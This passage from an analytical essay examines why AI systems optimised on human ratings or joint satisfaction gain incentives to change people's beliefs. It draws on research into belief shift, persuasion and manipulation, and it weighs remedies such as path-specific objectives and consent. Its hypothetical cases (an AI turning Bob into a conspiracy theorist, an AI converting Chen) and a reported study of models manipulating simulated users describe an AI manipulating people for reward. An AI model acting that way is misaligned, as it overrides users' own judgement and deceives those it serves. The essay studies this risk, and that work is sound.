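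In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would now rate the conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, so the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would now be appalled at the idea.

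Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent and the AI's actions have predictable effects. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then an AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings people give at each step will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because the AI loses reward only while persuading people, but keeps gaining afterwards. If the AI lost 12 points to irritation and wasted meetings while converting Chen, three decisions like the one about the spring would make up the loss.

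### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A short planning horizon would only partly solve the problem. An AI that looked one conversation ahead would never start converting Ana and Ben, since converting Ana alone gains nothing and converting Ben alone loses a point. It might still convert Chen, because that gain is immediate. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a case where short-sightedness makes things worse, because the clicks come immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

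A system meant to have a short horizon can also end up with a longer one. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will face, for instance by making users easier to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is *revealed* if the learner would find the behaviour with enough training, and *hidden* if it would not.

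In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number in the next round, so guessing high makes the learner do a little worse now and better later. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not learn to guess high. The researchers then used *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best fifth. Large populations often did learn to guess high, presumably because learners that happened to do so got easier numbers and survived.

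Krueger and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated news service, where showing users an article made them more interested in its topic. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows how selection speeds it up, not how real readers behave.

The same thing could happen in the town. A company might train several versions of its town adviser only to answer the question in front of them, then keep the version whose towns were most satisfied. If one version happened to be good at converting people like Chen, the company would select it without having asked for persuasion. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple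 tests but failed in the news simulation.

### How far AI can shift beliefs

An AI's incentive to change people's beliefs matters only if it can change them, and there is now a lot of evidence that it can. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Some then spent about eight minutes talking with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory, while the others talked with it about something else. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers checked again two months after the first experiment, and belief had not recovered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none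 as false.

An AI can change people's beliefs even when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told the AI to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, though arguing against it produced more of the very large changes. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods brought belief below where it had started. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

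*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points out of 100, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of the AI's claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average.

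*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than online workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters. Of the people who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. The advantage over the debaters vanished when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, so it seems to come from the amount of information an AI can supply.

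Chatbots can also change people's moral judgements. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the same people became more lenient or stricter depending on which way the chatbot argued, and that the shifts lasted at least two weeks.

Most of these shifts are too small to benefit the AI in the spring example, where Chen's belief has to pass 50%. Many small shifts could add up if an AI talks with people every day, but the experiments tested only one or a few conversations. Belief in a spirit may also be harder to change than belief in a conspiracy, because the AI in these studies persuaded people mainly with facts, and there are few facts about a spirit that leaves no trace. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that belief fell by only about 6 points among people who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world.

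There is much less evidence about religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tests how far models encourage or discourage moving between religions and reports persistent asymmetries, but it measures the models' answers, not what users go on to believe. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) collects posts by users, some of whom treat AI as a judge of religious doctrine. One Christian wrote of starting to turn to ChatGPT "more than to God". Neither source shows how often a conversation changes someone's faith.

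### Whether views are converging

If AI were already making people's beliefs more alike, we might expect their opinions to move closer together after they talk with it. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models, none instructed to persuade. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Opinions shifted in similar directions whichever model people used, but their spread rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not clearly different from the rise in the control group. The spread fell in the deliberative polls used for comparison, where citizens discuss an issue after reading balanced material.

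*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found the opposite in simulated group discussions, where a model instructed to be neutral pulled extreme opinions towards the middle. Language models simulated the participants, so the experiment with real people deserves more weight. But that experiment covered single conversations and couldn't detect a slow convergence over years.

### Whether deployed systems do it on purpose

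A system's ability to persuade people does not mean that it persuades them because their agreement makes its task easier. None of these studies shows a deployed system doing that, and I know of no evidence that one does.

The nearest evidence comes from simulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Some learned to manipulate the users who were open to it, for example by encouraging self-destructive habits, in ways that standard tests may miss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates real conversations for their potential to limit a user's ability to see the world accurately. A high rating would be a reason for concern, but it wouldn't show why the AI answered as it did. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference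 laundering", in which a system shapes the wishes it appears to serve, but presents this as a possible risk rather than a finding.

Today's chatbots are also mostly rated by one user at a time. A chatbot that Ana and Chen rate separately does best by agreeing with each of them, and this flattery would tend to keep their beliefs apart. The incentive to change people's beliefs arises when the reward depends on a joint decision. Companies and governments that want AI to settle disputes between groups would create this incentive, and they should look for its effects from the start. For example, they could give some towns an adviser trained to maximize joint satisfaction and others an adviser trained without that reward, then compare how far residents' beliefs moved.

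### Judging outcomes by earlier or later beliefs

One remedy is to score every outcome by what people believed before the AI spoke to them.

| What the AI does | Total by first beliefs | Total by later beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody's mind and builds the weir | 25 | 25 |
| Converts Ana and Ben and builds the dam | 10 | 30 |
| Converts Chen and builds nothing | 20 | 30 |

If a system judges options by people's first beliefs, it gains nothing by converting anyone, and it chooses the weir. But people's first beliefs include their mistakes. Ana's false belief that the weir would poison the wells left the weir with 19 points, against 20 for no works. If an engineer tested the wells, Ana would raise her score for the weir to 8, be glad that somebody had checked, and want the weir. A system that judges by first beliefs would still count the weir at 19, so it has no reason to order the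 test. Judging by first beliefs over a lifetime leads to the lock-in that Wei Dai feared.

Judging outcomes by people's initial beliefs doesn't even rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's main ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

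Judging by later beliefs credits the engineer's test with a gain of 5, since the best total rises from 20 to 25. But it credits converting Chen with the same gain, from 25 to 30. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a personal trainer. Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad it did. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, so no rule based only on ratings can approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles judging by later beliefs, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

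They suggest in passing that one could judge by correct beliefs instead. An engineer can supply correct beliefs about the wells, but for the spirit somebody would have to choose a probability, and that same choice made the merged world model so hard to build.

### Asking for consent

The AI could try to change people's beliefs only with their permission. This respects Ana more than converting her secretly, but it doesn't make the result fair. Suppose Chen agrees to talk about the spirit, while Ana and Ben refuse to discuss their beliefs. The AI can still reach 30 by changing Chen's beliefs, and the town then builds nothing because Chen was willing to talk.

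An AI can change people's beliefs even when they know it is an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told participants they were talking to an AI, and belief in conspiracy theories still fell. People's approval afterwards is also not a reliable test of whether the AI misled them. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, people the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger, and gained more trust in AI, than people it had argued out of one.

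A stricter version requires a policy to be what Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that it rates no lower than the AI doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. Diana's trainer fails, although she would have thanked it. In the town, if doing nothing means that nobody builds anything, both the dam and the weir fail, because Ana as a believer would rate each of them below building nothing.

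Hewitt and colleagues propose judging the process that changes people's opinions instead of the direction of the change. Their standard is the deliberative poll, and they found that the models shifted opinions in broadly the way deliberation had. By this standard, the engineer's test could be legitimate and a one-sided campaign illegitimate. But they warn against training models to match the polls, since an AI could produce the same shifts by different means. A town would also need a record of how balanced discussion changes beliefs about spirits.

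### Removing the reason to influence people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, would leave people free to change and take away the AI's reason for changing them. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it deliberately. Political beliefs may be an example. They draw a diagram of what causes what, and find that the AI has an incentive to control the delicate part exactly when some path runs from its action through that part to its reward. They then cut the path. If $a$ is an action, $\bar a$ a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the state that the delicate part would have been in after the default, the AI maximises

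$$E\bigl[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\bigr].$$

It counts what its action does to everything else and ignores any benefit that comes through the delicate part.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its rewards as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way.

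In the town, the residents' beliefs would need the most care. If the AI converted Chen to belief in the spirit and built nothing, that would count for 20, because the AI would have to use the scores Chen would have given without its intervention. If Chen instead came to believe in the spirit after talking with Ana, the AI would use Chen's new scores in its next decision, so nobody would be held to their old beliefs.

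Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It stops the AI from trying to cause a change but not from causing one by accident. When they tried it on the news simulation, users' interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. They suppose that political beliefs are fairly stable because people hear arguments from all directions. Belief in a spirit known only to a few families in one valley may not have that protection, and a chatbot that everyone consults and that treats spirits as folklore could gradually weaken the belief with no incentive to do so. Somebody also has to choose the default action and decide which beliefs are delicate.

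It has the same trouble with teaching. If Ana's belief about the wells is delicate, the AI gets no credit for correcting it, and her mistake keeps the town from building anything. Krueger and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that we don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

The town could be cautious only about the AI changing beliefs about hidden variables, and reward it for correcting beliefs that anyone can check. That would get the wells tested. But the AI could still use true statements about observables to change beliefs about the spirit. It could show Chen every old record of an illness that followed digging near the spring, and leave out the years when people dug and nobody fell ill. Costello and colleagues tested something similar by telling their AI to use only accurate arguments. Its claims became much more accurate, but it still raised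 belief in the conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, by about 4.6 points. The residents would be safer if Ana, Ben and Chen each chose some of the records and tests that everyone would see.
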